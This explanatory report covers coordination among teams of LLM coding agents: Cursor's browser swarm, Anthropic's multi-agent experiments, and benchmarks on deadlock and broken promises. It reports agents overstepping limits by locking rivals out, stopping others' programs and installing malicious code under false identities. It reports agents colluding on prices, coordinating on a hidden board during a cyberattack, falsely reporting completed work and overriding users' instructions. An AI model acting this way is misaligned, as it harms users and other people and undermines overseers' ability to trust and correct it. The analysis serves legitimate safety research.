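An agent that crashes between reading and writing leaves nothing locked, and no agent has to remember to release anything. Lin found this method simpler and more robust than the lock, although it did not end the agents' confusion. The check protects only the file. If A crashes after step 2, the file still lists A as the owner of task 7, and the other agents may keep avoiding that task.

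The drawback is repeated work. Suppose 20 agents each update the file once every ten minutes. If an agent takes five seconds between reading and writing, about 15% of its writes will fail because another agent got there first. If it takes 30 seconds, about 61% will fail. After a failed claim, the agent only has to read the file again and choose another task.

Failures waste much more work when an agent has to redo the task itself. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, gave two agents pairs of office or server-administration tasks chosen to conflict. With optimistic control, an agent had to start over 0.95 times per trial on average. The pair took slightly longer than two agents working one after the other, and cost 1.83 times as much. Locks gave a speed-up of only 4%. Without coordination, the agents worked faster but produced a correct result in only 13% of trials. Ordinary tasks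 would conflict less often, so these figures show the effect of frequent conflicts.

*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called STORM that reduces the overhead by checking every change as an agent makes it. STORM rejects a change if another agent has altered any file the first agent has read. It then sends the first agent the new text and briefly reserves the file that agent was trying to change, so that two agents cannot keep invalidating each other's work.

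On 16 programming projects, teams of up to four agents using STORM passed an average of 82.5% of each project's tests, compared with 63.8% for teams whose agents worked on separate copies and merged them afterwards. Raising the limit to eight agents improved the results further, but the share of changes accepted fell from 81.2% to 67.1%. Each STORM team had a manager that divided up the work, so the results do not show that optimistic control is enough for a team without one.

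### Agents that avoided hard tasks

It was not enough for Cursor's agents, which all had equal status. They chose small, safe changes and avoided difficult tasks. No agent took responsibility for a hard problem or for making a whole feature work, and the team kept working for long periods without making progress.

The bonus that reduced churn among drones might not have helped Cursor's agents, because they could have finished every task they started without starting the hard ones.

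Lin blames the agents' caution on the lack of hierarchy. That is plausible, because agents that choose their own work can always choose something easy, and a large change is more likely to conflict with another agent's. But a hierarchy did not remove the caution entirely. In July 2026, Lin reported in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that agents in teams with planners still avoided changing core code when it needed changing. He thinks they learned this from working in existing codebases alongside humans.

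Cursor's remedy was to let agents make core changes they think are worthwhile, even if those changes break other agents' code. The agent making the change leaves a comment explaining why. Other agents find the comment when their code stops compiling, and update their work to match. If Lin is right about the cause, some of the agents' caution came from the models themselves and would have appeared however the team was organized.

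### From one lead agent to a tree of planners

After the flat team failed, Cursor gave agents separate roles. A planner set out the approach and the required results. An executor was responsible for achieving those results and assigned tasks to workers. When the executor had finished, a judge decided whether the team needed another round.

Putting one agent in charge solved many of the coordination problems, but each round took as long as its slowest worker. The team also found it hard to adjust a plan made entirely in advance, and some agents kept working in an unproductive direction until the next round.

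Cursor then dropped the separate planner and let the executor plan continuously, without waiting for every worker. It also removed the judge, because the agents were reasonably good at following instructions to completion. The executor now had to plan, explore the code, assign tasks, check on workers, review and edit their work, merge it, and decide when the project was complete. It began to pause at random, stop running other agents, do the work itself, or announce too early that it had finished. Lin concluded that the executor had too many roles.

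The design Cursor kept separates planning from coding. A root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. If its job is too large, it creates subplanners, each responsible for one part, and these can create their own subplanners. Each worker completes one task in its own copy of the code and has no contact with other workers. The worker's final report includes any concerns and unexpected findings, so the planner that requested the task can change course without stopping the whole team.

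Workers still competed for resources the plan didn't cover. Git, which manages versions of the code, and Cargo, which builds Rust programs, both use their own locks, and hundreds of agents compiling the browser at once overloaded the disk. A later run split the browser into many self-contained packages. The agents then spent much less time waiting for code to compile, and throughput rose several times over.

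Cursor gave agents in the flat team a tool for waiting on a teammate's work, but they rarely used it. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) describes a later case in which an agent needed the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs programs in web pages. Because other agents were still building one, the agent added an existing engine from outside the project instead of waiting, with the plan to replace it later. This let the agent keep working but left the project with two engines.

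Cursor also tried an integrator, an agent that checked quality and merged the workers' changes. Cursor added it to reduce contention among workers all trying to merge at once. But with hundreds of workers, the integrator became a bottleneck, and Cursor removed it. Lin wrote in January that workers could already handle conflicts themselves.

By July he had changed his mind. He reported that workers were bad at resolving conflicts and tended to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own. Cursor now sends each conflict to a neutral agent, which does part of the integrator's old job. Only conflicting changes go through this agent, so the rest do not have to queue.

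### When every commit had to be correct

For a time, Cursor required the code to be completely correct before every commit (a saved set of changes). One typing mistake could then stop the whole team. Workers left their own tasks to fix the error, and many got in one another's way trying to make the same repair. This was almost the opposite of a lost token, because every agent was free to fix the error and none had sole charge of it.

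Cursor solved this by letting agents commit code with small errors, assuming a teammate would soon fix them. Lin describes the resulting error rate as small and steady. He suggests keeping a separate release version that an agent regularly updates and corrects.

Even if the error rate is steady and agents fix each error quickly, the code may almost never compile. Suppose a team makes 1,000 commits an hour, 2% of them introduce an error that stops the program from compiling, and each error lasts 15 minutes. On average, five errors will be present at any time. If they arise independently, the program will compile less than 1% of the time.

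Similarly, an outside developer went back through about 100 of the browser's commits and could not find one that compiled cleanly (embedding-shapes, 2026, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*).

### How good the browser was

The final system ran for a week without human intervention. It made 10 million tool calls (actions such as running a command) and peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. Lin told Willison that about 2,000 agents were working at the peak, on machines that each ran about 300. Most commits caused no merge conflict, which Lin credits to how the planners divided the work.

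The browser was less impressive than these figures suggest. After Cursor added build instructions, Willison got it running and found that pages were legible but had visible faults (*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, 2026). Software Improvement Group rated the code's maintainability at 1.3 out of 5, among the worst 5% of systems the firm sees (*We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender*, 2026). The firm sells the software that produced this rating, but the low score fits the other criticism.

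Cursor never presented the browser as a finished product. One of its engineers told Goldman he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today" (*Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, 2026).

It is also unclear how much the extra agents contributed. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes how embedding-shapes built a basic browser in three days with a single agent. That browser had 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1.6 million in Cursor's. A person directed the agent, so the conditions were not equal, but the comparison shows that lines of code are a poor measure of what a team achieves.

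Lin's account of the lock failures is more convincing than his account of the successes. Cursor had little reason to invent failures in its own system, and it recorded every agent's messages and actions with timestamps. But Lin doesn't say how many locks were forgotten, and he doesn't compare the designs on the same task in either of his first two posts. Cursor was also changing its models and prompts, so the improvement after each redesign may have had several causes.

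### The same task with an old and a new team

Cursor's July report provides a better comparison. Cursor gave the old and new versions of the team the same models and the same time limit to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. After four hours, teams running the new version passed 73% to 85% of a hidden set of tests, while those running the old version passed 11% to 77%.

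The clearest difference appeared with a model called Grok 4.5:

| | Old team | New team |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | Under 2 hours, then paused | 4 hours |
| Merge conflicts | More than 70,000 | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages created | 54 | 9 |

In the old team, 1,173 agents worked on the worst file. The team made about 70 times as many commits per hour as the new one, and Lin suspects that most of those commits were wasted effort. Its 54 packages included three separate ones for SQL, the language used to query databases, because planners unaware of one another had started the same work. Similarly, several of Xu's drones started the same plan. Hierarchy and separate copies of the code evidently did not prevent conflicts in every project.

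The new team's planners have to make design decisions themselves and make sure that no two subplanners decide the same question. They record their decisions in shared documents. Agents can also flag a file that has grown too large, and the system blocks new commits to it while another agent splits it up. Cursor introduced these changes together, along with a replacement for Git and the neutral merging agent, so the test cannot show how much each one helped. Cursor also ran the test on a product it was developing.

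The results also depended on the model. Cursor left GPT-5.6 Sol out of the comparison because it went into runaway spirals that the other models did not. The lock failures happened with models from late 2025, probably GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2, and newer models might handle a lock better. Lin's posts do not report a repeat of the lock test.

### Other teams of coding agents

Other developers have reduced the need for locks by giving agents less to share. In *CORAL* (2026), a system in which agents search for better solutions to a problem, agents record each attempt in a separate file. They therefore don't need to lock a file before recording an attempt, and the developers observed no file conflicts.

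Claims can also work when agents have to share code. *AgentRoom* (2026) describes agents that use a dedicated tool to announce which file they are editing. Teammates can still edit a claimed file, but there were no semantic conflicts in the main test, meaning changes that merge without an error but do not work together. Each claim covers a single file, so a claim that an agent forgot to release would not stop the whole team the way Cursor's lock did.

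Gas Town, an independent system for running many coding agents, has the kind of central merging step that Cursor removed. Its documentation on pkg.go.dev describes a queue that tests and merges changes in batches. Other agents watch for stuck workers and start a recovery, a safeguard that Cursor's lock lacked. However, Gas Town's creator, Steve Yegge, used it only to build Gas Town itself. Yegge, quoted in Willison (2026), says it worked well with Anthropic's models up to Opus 4.6 but failed with Opus 4.7, which kept adjusting Gas Town instead of starting the real work.

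## Anthropic's teams of identical agents: same choices, same bug, rival goals

In February 2026 Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported that 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 had written a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions for a processor. The team had neither the planners that Cursor settled on nor a central merging step like Gas Town's. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The finished compiler had 100,000 lines and could build a working copy of the Linux operating system for three types of processor, although for one of them it relied on GCC, an established compiler, for part of the start-up code.

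Each agent had its own copy of the code and repeated the same cycle:

1. It reserved a task by adding a lock file named after it, for example one for handling "if" statements.
2. It did the work, merged in the other agents' changes, uploaded the result and deleted the lock file.
3. The surrounding software started a new session, with no memory of the last one, and that session picked another task.

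The team had no orchestrator, and the agents could not message one another, though they kept shared notes in the repository. Each agent usually took whatever problem seemed the most obvious next step. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could generally resolve them.

Carlini mentions no expiry date on the locks, so they appear to have met the conditions for a lost token. One agent stopped without warning when it accidentally shut down the program that kept it running. If it held a lock then, the task would have stayed blocked until somebody deleted the lock file, but Carlini doesn't say whether this happened.

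### Sixteen agents on one bug

The arrangement worked well while the tasks were separate. The test suite had hundreds of independent tests, so each agent could work on a different failure. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent worked on getting a different small open-source program to compile.

Then the agents reached one very large task, the Linux kernel, which is the core of the operating system. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the other agents' fixes, so having 16 agents no longer helped.

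Locks alone could not solve this. A kernel that doesn't work shows that the compiler has made a mistake somewhere, but it doesn't give the agents a list of separate mistakes to claim. Carlini made the mistakes separable by using GCC as a reference:

1. A test program picks a random small share of the kernel's files for the team's compiler, and GCC compiles the rest.
2. If the resulting kernel works, the agent can rule out the files in its share.
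3. If the kernel fails, the agent hands some of the suspect files back to GCC and tests again, which narrows the search.

Suppose the kernel has 1,000 files, ten of which each trigger a different bug, and every agent starts with a random 100 files. Each agent will get one faulty file on average. An agent with exactly one can find it in about seven more builds, because each build can halve the number of files left to check. If each of the 16 agents ends up with one of the ten bugs at random, the team will be working on about eight different bugs at once.

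Some failures appeared only when the team's compiler handled two particular files together, so finding them took a further search for such pairs. The compiler could eventually handle every file. Carlini did not run the two arrangements side by side, but the team was stuck before the change and made progress after it, which is fairly good evidence that the undivided task was the obstacle.

He used randomness in a similar way to save time on testing. Each agent could run a sample of 1% or 10% of the tests. The sample stayed the same for that agent, so the agent could tell when its own changes had broken something. Samples differed between agents so that the team still covered all the tests. He also gave some agents lasting roles, such as merging duplicate code or writing documentation.

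### Merging code in larger teams

Anthropic's experiments of August 2026 included one task that needed little of this care, because an agent that missed a flaw did not undermine anyone else's work. It gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects and review one another's findings. With a model called Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. However, the team processed about four times as much text and could search anywhere, whereas the separate agents had to search particular places. Within those places, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per amount of text processed.

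Building a game is different because the parts depend on one another. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours making a text-based fantasy web game. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) and access to a forum and a code repository. Anthropic told some teams to organise themselves and gave others a list of groups to form, such as programmers and play testers. In other teams, it named one agent chief executive and told the other agents to take assignments from it.

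These instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad, with baffling interfaces, and hard to learn. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiments, argues that the chief executive was only a role in a prompt, with no power to cancel work or control a budget. That may be why the role helped so little. Cursor's planners, by contrast, controlled which tasks their workers received.

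The clearest differences were between models. In the names of Anthropic's models, a higher number within a family such as Sonnet or Opus means a newer version. Anthropic counted how many pull requests, which are proposed changes to the shared code, the teams merged by the end. It also measured how much agents worked on the same files. If $p_f$ is the proportion of file $f$ that an agent wrote, its code-sharing score is

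$$\frac{\sum_f p_f(1-p_f)}{\sum_f p_f}$$

For example, an agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores 0.18, while one that wrote every line of its files scores zero.

| Model | Share of pull requests merged | Work on the same files |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Low, and much lower in large teams | Some |
| Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | High | Very little |
| Sonnet 5 | High | Relatively high |

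In teams of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they closed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents mostly avoided conflicts by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged most of their changes.

Anthropic treats the isolation of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents as a weakness. It could equally be a sensible division of labour, since Cursor kept its workers apart on purpose. Deciding between these readings depends on whether the separate files worked together as a game, which is hard to judge because all the games were poor. Sonnet 5 agents coordinated better but did not produce a good game either.

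### Why copies choose alike

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents running on the same model started at the same time. Eighteen of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the repository) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". A name clash does little harm by itself, but this one shows how similar the agents' first decisions were.

The agents also made similar choices on much more open-ended tasks. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents across several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a team to have each member create something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer, which draws scenes by following paths of light, or a compiler that could compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another.

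The flood drones were in different positions, but copies of an agent that start with the same instructions and the same empty repository have nothing similar to distinguish them. Their choices are correlated, so knowing what one agent picked makes it easier to predict what the others picked.

Suppose 30 agents each pick one of 30 tasks without knowing the others' picks. The table gives averages for four ways of choosing. In the last two rows, agents that don't pick the favourite choose at random among the other 29 tasks.

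| How the agents choose | Tasks with at least one agent | Tasks with none | Agents on the favourite task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each has a different task assigned | 30 | 0 | 1 |
| At random | 19 | 11 | 1 |
| 60% chance of picking the favourite | 11 | 19 | 18 |
| 90% chance of picking the favourite | 4 | 26 | 27 |

Even when agents choose tasks at random, more than a third of the tasks are left undone. If one task is as popular as the branch name was, nearly two-thirds are left undone and 18 agents do the same job.

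Locks would stop the duplicate work, but the agents could still collide while claiming tasks. If all 30 try for the most obvious task first, one gets it and the other 29 try for the next most obvious, and so on, so the team needs 465 attempts to hand out 30 tasks. The extra attempts hardly matter if each one only means adding a small file, as it did in the compiler project, but they matter a lot if agents discover the collision only after doing the work.

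Correlation also makes it more likely that most of a team will make the same mistake at once. Suppose each of 30 agents has a 5% chance of making a particular mistake. If they err independently, an average of 1.5 agents will make it, and there is practically no chance that more than half will. If they always decide alike, the average is still 1.5, but all 30 make the mistake 5% of the time and none do otherwise. A majority vote would therefore protect only the team whose agents err independently.

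Acting alike can help agents when the task rewards it. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product at the same cost, each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. The sellers coordinated successfully, which was bad for any buyers. In another game, where agents gained by betraying one another but lost if they all did so, they all chose the same strategy and betrayed one another at once.

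Agents can also come to act alike by influencing one another. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson describes how OpenAI agents coordinated through a hidden message board during a cyberattack on the company Hugging Face. At least one agent cited its peers' actions in its reasoning as grounds for continuing. Anderson cautions that the agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much the influence added. He also warns that something in a shared environment, such as a code repository, could make many copies of an agent misbehave at once without communicating.

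Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude. But different information helps only if the agents use it. In another test, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four pointed to the wrong option, while facts known only to individual members pointed to the right one. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of most models chose correctly 17% to 36% of the time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents reached about 85%, and a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

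### A queue with 2.4 million requests

Correlated choices can be wasteful when agents share a limited resource. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents quickly set up background programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests.

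Ten such programs, each sending 30 requests a second, would produce 2.4 million requests in a little over two hours. Asking often makes sense for an agent if the others ask rarely. When all of them do it, none of them gains an advantage and the system must handle the extra traffic. These agents kept asking, unlike the stalled Waymo cars, which waited for an answer.

The ratio of requests to accepted jobs may overstate how badly the run went, because many requests were probably repeated attempts to submit the same job. Anthropic does not report how many jobs the system could have accepted with fewer requests, so the run is good evidence of contention but not of how much work the agents lost.

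Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules for using the resource, and adds that this would depend on their instructions and how willing the model is to cooperate. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* instead proposes building request quotas and minimum waiting times into the system. That seems safer, because a quota works whether or not the agents agree to it. The waiting times should also be partly random, because identical agents that fail at the same moment and wait exactly one minute will all return together.

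### Three agents with incompatible instructions

The compiler agents shared one goal. Anthropic also tested agents whose instructions could not all be carried out. In each episode, three instances of the same model had to convert the same Python program, which ran on a fourth machine, into another programming language, one into Rust, one into Go and one into TypeScript. The instances started with no information about one another. The researchers ran 120 episodes per model and observed each for four hours.

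This is a direct case of conflicting commitments, without any lost message or machine fault. All the models tested quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, and began sabotaging the others' work and protecting their own. Agents locked one another out of accounts, repeatedly stopped one another's programs and installed malicious code under a false identity.

The agents all misread one another's motives in the same way. That could have made the conflict worse, since each agent saw another's defensive step as further proof of hostility. The experiment can't confirm this because it did not include teams of different models.

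Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

- Force: one agent ended the conflict by removing the others' access.
- Passivity: all but one of the agents refused to take any further part.
- Truce: all the agents agreed to a resolution, by standing down or in some other way.
- Not settled: the conflict was still going on after four hours.

With Mythos 5, about 118 of 120 episodes (98%) ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled, and each model left dozens unresolved. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly reached a settlement within two hours. Passivity accounted for some of the remaining endings.

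The figure for Mythos 5 reflects only how each episode ended. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent won by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models do not necessarily coordinate better and may take forceful action sooner.

### What counts as a truce

In many of the successful episodes, the agents realised their instructions conflicted. They apologised in notes attached to their code, removed the harmful programs, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in. This left the choice of language to the people who had given the instructions.

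Several Mythos 5 teams settled the matter themselves by converting the program into all three languages, comparing how fast the versions ran, and keeping the fastest. In the case Anthropic describes, the Rust agent proposed the contest, expected Rust to win, and reasoned about how to avoid appearing to pick measures that favoured Rust. The other two agents accepted the result and gave up the tasks their users had set.

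*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* objects that two of the three users lost what they had asked for, without any say in the decision. This is a strong objection because the share of truces measures whether the agents stopped fighting, and it can be high even when many users don't get what they wanted.

Auctions between drones avoid this problem because all the bids measure progress towards a common goal, so the operator loses nothing when a task goes to a better-placed drone. The three migration agents had no common measure until their contest introduced speed as one. None of the users had asked for speed, and the agent that proposed the contest had an interest in the outcome.

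### How common such conflicts are

The researchers created the conflict deliberately, and the agents had administrator rights that let them lock one another out. The 120 episodes therefore show how such a conflict develops once it has started, but not how often one would start in ordinary use. Anthropic also ran the tests on its own products, using only Claude models.

Anthropic says that behaviour in a real deployment inspired the experiment. The system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published for Mythos 5 in June 2026 offers some support for this. Monitoring of the company's internal use found agents shutting down programs that other agents on the same machine were running. These cases were rarer than several other kinds of misbehaviour that together appeared in less than 0.01% of the model outputs monitored.

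That figure can't be compared with the experiment's results because most outputs come from agents with no rival nearby. The rate could be much higher among agents that share a machine, even if the overall rate is low. Anderson expects that more aggressive training could make agents pursue their tasks so hard that smaller mistakes in their instructions would lead to conflict, even in teams meant to cooperate.

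### Anthropic's explanation and the proposed remedies

Anthropic suspects that to get out of such conflicts, agents need to consider what the other agents are trying to do and how they will react, and need the judgement to stop and ask a human when their instructions are ambiguous. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to consider the other agents in this way. Stopping to ask is in tension with what users want from agents, which is to work for long periods without supervision.

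According to Anthropic, the models understand in the abstract that other sources have their own interests and that a consensus can be wrong, but they are not disposed to act on this unless prompted. People in a dispute can rely on reputation, shared norms and ways to appeal a decision, while an agent may have no reputation to lose and nobody to appeal to. Organisations also hold long meetings before they act because human work is expensive. Explaining a task to another agent takes about as much work as doing it, so agents may not develop the same habits.

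The post proposes both environments that put agents under social pressures like those that shaped human cooperation and new systems for interaction between agents that can copy and improve themselves. It does not specify or test either.

*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* makes more concrete proposals, all of which put rules where the agents cannot change them. Besides quotas, it recommends automatic stops when agents keep overwriting one another, narrower access rights, and an independent check that the result is what the user wanted. These proposals are also untested, but it is easier to see how they would have applied to the migration. Without administrator rights, an agent would have found it much harder to lock the others out. But the three agents could still have kept replacing one another's versions of the program, so the team would also have needed the automatic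 stop and a person to choose the language.

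## Controlled tests of LLM teams: deadlock, broken promises and lost information

In Anthropic's experiments, several things could go wrong in the same run, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed. Other researchers have run narrower tests, giving LLM agents one kind of coordination problem and changing one condition at a time.

### Deadlock at a table of five

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) uses the dining philosophers problem, Edsger Dijkstra's classic puzzle about deadlock. Five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left, every fork is taken and everyone waits for a neighbour to put one down.

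In DPBench, each philosopher is an LLM agent that can see only who holds the two forks beside it. At each step it can grab the left fork, grab the right fork, put down what it holds, or wait. The agents acted one after another in some runs and all at once in others. The table gives the share of runs that ended in deadlock, with each figure based on 20 or 30 runs.

| Model | Acting in turn | Acting at once |
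|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 55% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 70% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 90% |
| Random choices | 0% | 13% |

When the agents acted at the same time, random choices caused fewer deadlocks than any of the models, although the difference from GPT-5.2 could be due to chance. This fits the tendency of identical agents to choose alike. Acting in turn removes most of the problem because each agent can see what its neighbour has just done. Opus 4.5 was an exception because its agents waited too often. They waited in 36% of their actions, compared with 11% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and many runs reached the 30-step limit, which DPBench also counts as deadlock.

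The benchmark also defines deadlock strictly, recording one as soon as every fork is taken and no agent has two, even though any agent could put its fork down at the next step. The figures therefore measure how often agents reached this state, but not whether they could have got out of it.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried to reduce deadlocks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had done worst. One round of messages before each action barely changed the deadlock rate, which was 87%. With three rounds there were no deadlocks in 20 runs, and with five rounds there was one. The agents needed time to settle on different actions. After three rounds, they did what they had announced about 76% of the time.

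The agents also avoided deadlock in every run without any messages by following a simple rule. Even-numbered agents reached for the right fork first, and odd-numbered agents reached for the left. They ate more often under this rule than after three rounds of messages. With only 20 runs, however, zero deadlocks is compatible with a true deadlock rate of up to about 16%.

The rules of interaction strongly affect whether a team deadlocks, but the model matters too. Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the rules, and not the model's capability, determine whether a team deadlocks, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had very different deadlock rates under identical rules.

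Larger groups deadlocked less often. With ten philosophers, the rate fell from 90% to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 77% to 17% for Llama 4 Maverick. This deadlock requires everyone at the table to reach for the same side. If each agent has a 60% chance of reaching left, this happens about 9% of the time with five agents but only about 0.6% of the time with ten.

That advantage comes from the shape of the table. In a shared codebase, two agents may be enough to block each other, and a team of ten has 45 pairs, compared with ten pairs in a team of five. The models also date from 2025, and the studies below tested newer models only on other kinds of contention.

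### Promises between coding agents

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents two features to add to the same open-source library, one feature each. The features were compatible, but most pairs of features required changes to the same parts of the code. Each agent worked in its own copy of the code and could message its partner at any time. Software then merged the two sets of changes, and the agents succeeded only if the result passed the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent built both features.

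| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

These are shares of 652 tasks. Pairs of GPT-5 agents succeeded just as often when Khatua and colleagues took away the messaging tool. Messages did reduce merge conflicts, because agents used them to agree on who would edit which lines, but the agents were worse at agreeing on what the code should do.

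In one case, both agents had to extend the same function, which sorts items into groups. One was adding an option to make it case-sensitive, and the other was adding an option to reverse the order. They exchanged ten messages, mostly about line numbers. The second agent reported the wrong default for the first agent's option, and neither noticed.

Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failed runs by hand to find out why pairs failed. In 42%, an agent had learned what its partner was doing but carried on as if the partner's work did not exist. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. In the remaining 26%, the agents failed to exchange important information, for example because one did not answer a direct question.

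In one broken promise, an agent said it would add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner had relied on the report and could not see the agent's copy of the code. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents paste the relevant code into their messages so that a partner has something to verify.

With only 50 cases, the true share of failures that involve a broken promise could be anywhere from about 21% to 46%. Khatua and colleagues also did not count the promises agents kept, so this share is not the rate at which agents break promises.

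CooperBench also lacks the safeguards that Cursor eventually added. No planner divided the work to avoid overlaps, and the only help with merging came from a small model trained to resolve trivial conflicts. The results are a fair guide to how two agents work on their own, but a working team could repair many of these failures after the merge.

In a smaller test with 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. If each agent had the same independent chance of getting its own part right, success would have fallen only to about 57% with three and 47% with four. The steeper fall suggests that conflicts between agents added to the failures.

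Newer models also perform worse when they work separately. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), four agents tried to fix and merge four users' code changes before a deadline that left too little time for all of them. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 81% of the value of the best possible plan, compared with 92% when one agent handled all four changes. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 93%. These gaps are smaller than in CooperBench, but the measures are too different to show that newer models have improved.

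### Information that arrives too late or goes unused

*Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes Silo-Bench, a benchmark that spreads the information for each problem across several agents. Its developers ran its 30 algorithmic tasks under 54 configurations. The agents formed sensible communication networks and exchanged the right information, but they repeatedly failed to combine it into a correct answer. As teams grew, the extra coordination eventually cancelled the benefit of working in parallel.

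For example, several agents might each hold part of a list of numbers and have to find the most common one. Every agent could receive all the counts and still add them up incorrectly. Meiklejohn regards this as a failure of reasoning that better messaging cannot fix. Newer models may do better, as Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's test with facts divided among four agents.

Paliskara and colleagues found a simpler problem with timing. In one of their tests, 4, 8 or 16 people each had an agent, and the agents placed a joint food order or booked a trip. The models were Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, sol and terra. One person had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent acting for everyone honoured the request about twice as often as a team whose agents could message one another.

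In 94% to 99% of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed it, but the request had reached that agent's context in only 47% to 67%. The rest were stale reads, in which the agent acted on an order that no longer matched what the group wanted.

Paliskara and colleagues then reran the failed runs with a check that prevented an agent from placing the order while it had unread messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these reruns honoured the request, compared with 45% of reruns without the check. Luck therefore accounts for much of the improvement, but the check still made a clear difference. Written rules against ordering too early also helped the Claude teams, although the teams still did much worse than the single agent.

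A test of clinic scheduling shows how hard it can be to tell missing information from poor judgement. Teams of 17 to 52 agents, each acting for one caller, had to get urgent patients into a clinic with a full calendar. In some scenarios, the facts that made a patient urgent arrived over several calls. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams missed such a patient's deadline, at least one agent had all the facts. The agents often booked a later day because they were reluctant to move a routine appointment.

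When Paliskara and colleagues told the Opus 5 agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers, and book the visit before ending the call, success across all the clinic scenarios rose from 71% to 95%. Much of the original failure therefore came from agents misjudging the clinic's priorities, a mistake that an agent working alone could also make.

### Damaged messages

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, damaged messages on purpose. Their study covers more than 29,000 runs of 100 tasks, including online shopping, website administration and software repair. They used DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B, none of which is among the strongest current models, and three team structures:

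- In the chain, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier passes it to an agent that makes the final decision.
- The "flat" team is the same chain, but the worker also sends its evidence straight to the agent that decides.
- In the hierarchy, a supervisor delegates the task to a worker and checks what comes back.

When a message fault occurred, flat teams still completed 53% of tasks, while chains and hierarchies completed about 3%. The name "flat" is misleading because these teams were chains with a second route for the evidence, not teams of equals. The faults in the main test did not affect that second route.

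The choice of faults also favoured the flat team, because five of the six types affected the worker's final handover, where the second route helps most. When a fault affected an earlier message, the flat team's advantage shrank to less than one percentage point. The study is strong evidence for sending important results by two independent routes, but it does not show that teams without a leader are more robust.

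Agents sometimes recovered by collecting the information again. In 110 of the website administration runs with DeepSeek, the worker lost a table it had requested. It obtained another table in 82 of these runs, 74 of which succeeded. All 28 runs without another table failed.

About 21% of the failures with complete records were silent, meaning they gave no immediate signal. The share was 76% when part of a message went missing and zero when the evidence at the final handover never arrived. A team can notice that it is still waiting for a message, but a message with a missing part may look complete.

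In one silent failure, a verifier accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. The final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the evidence did not support it. Some of the study's failures may therefore be less serious than wrong answers, though they would still be a problem for a user who needs to check the work.

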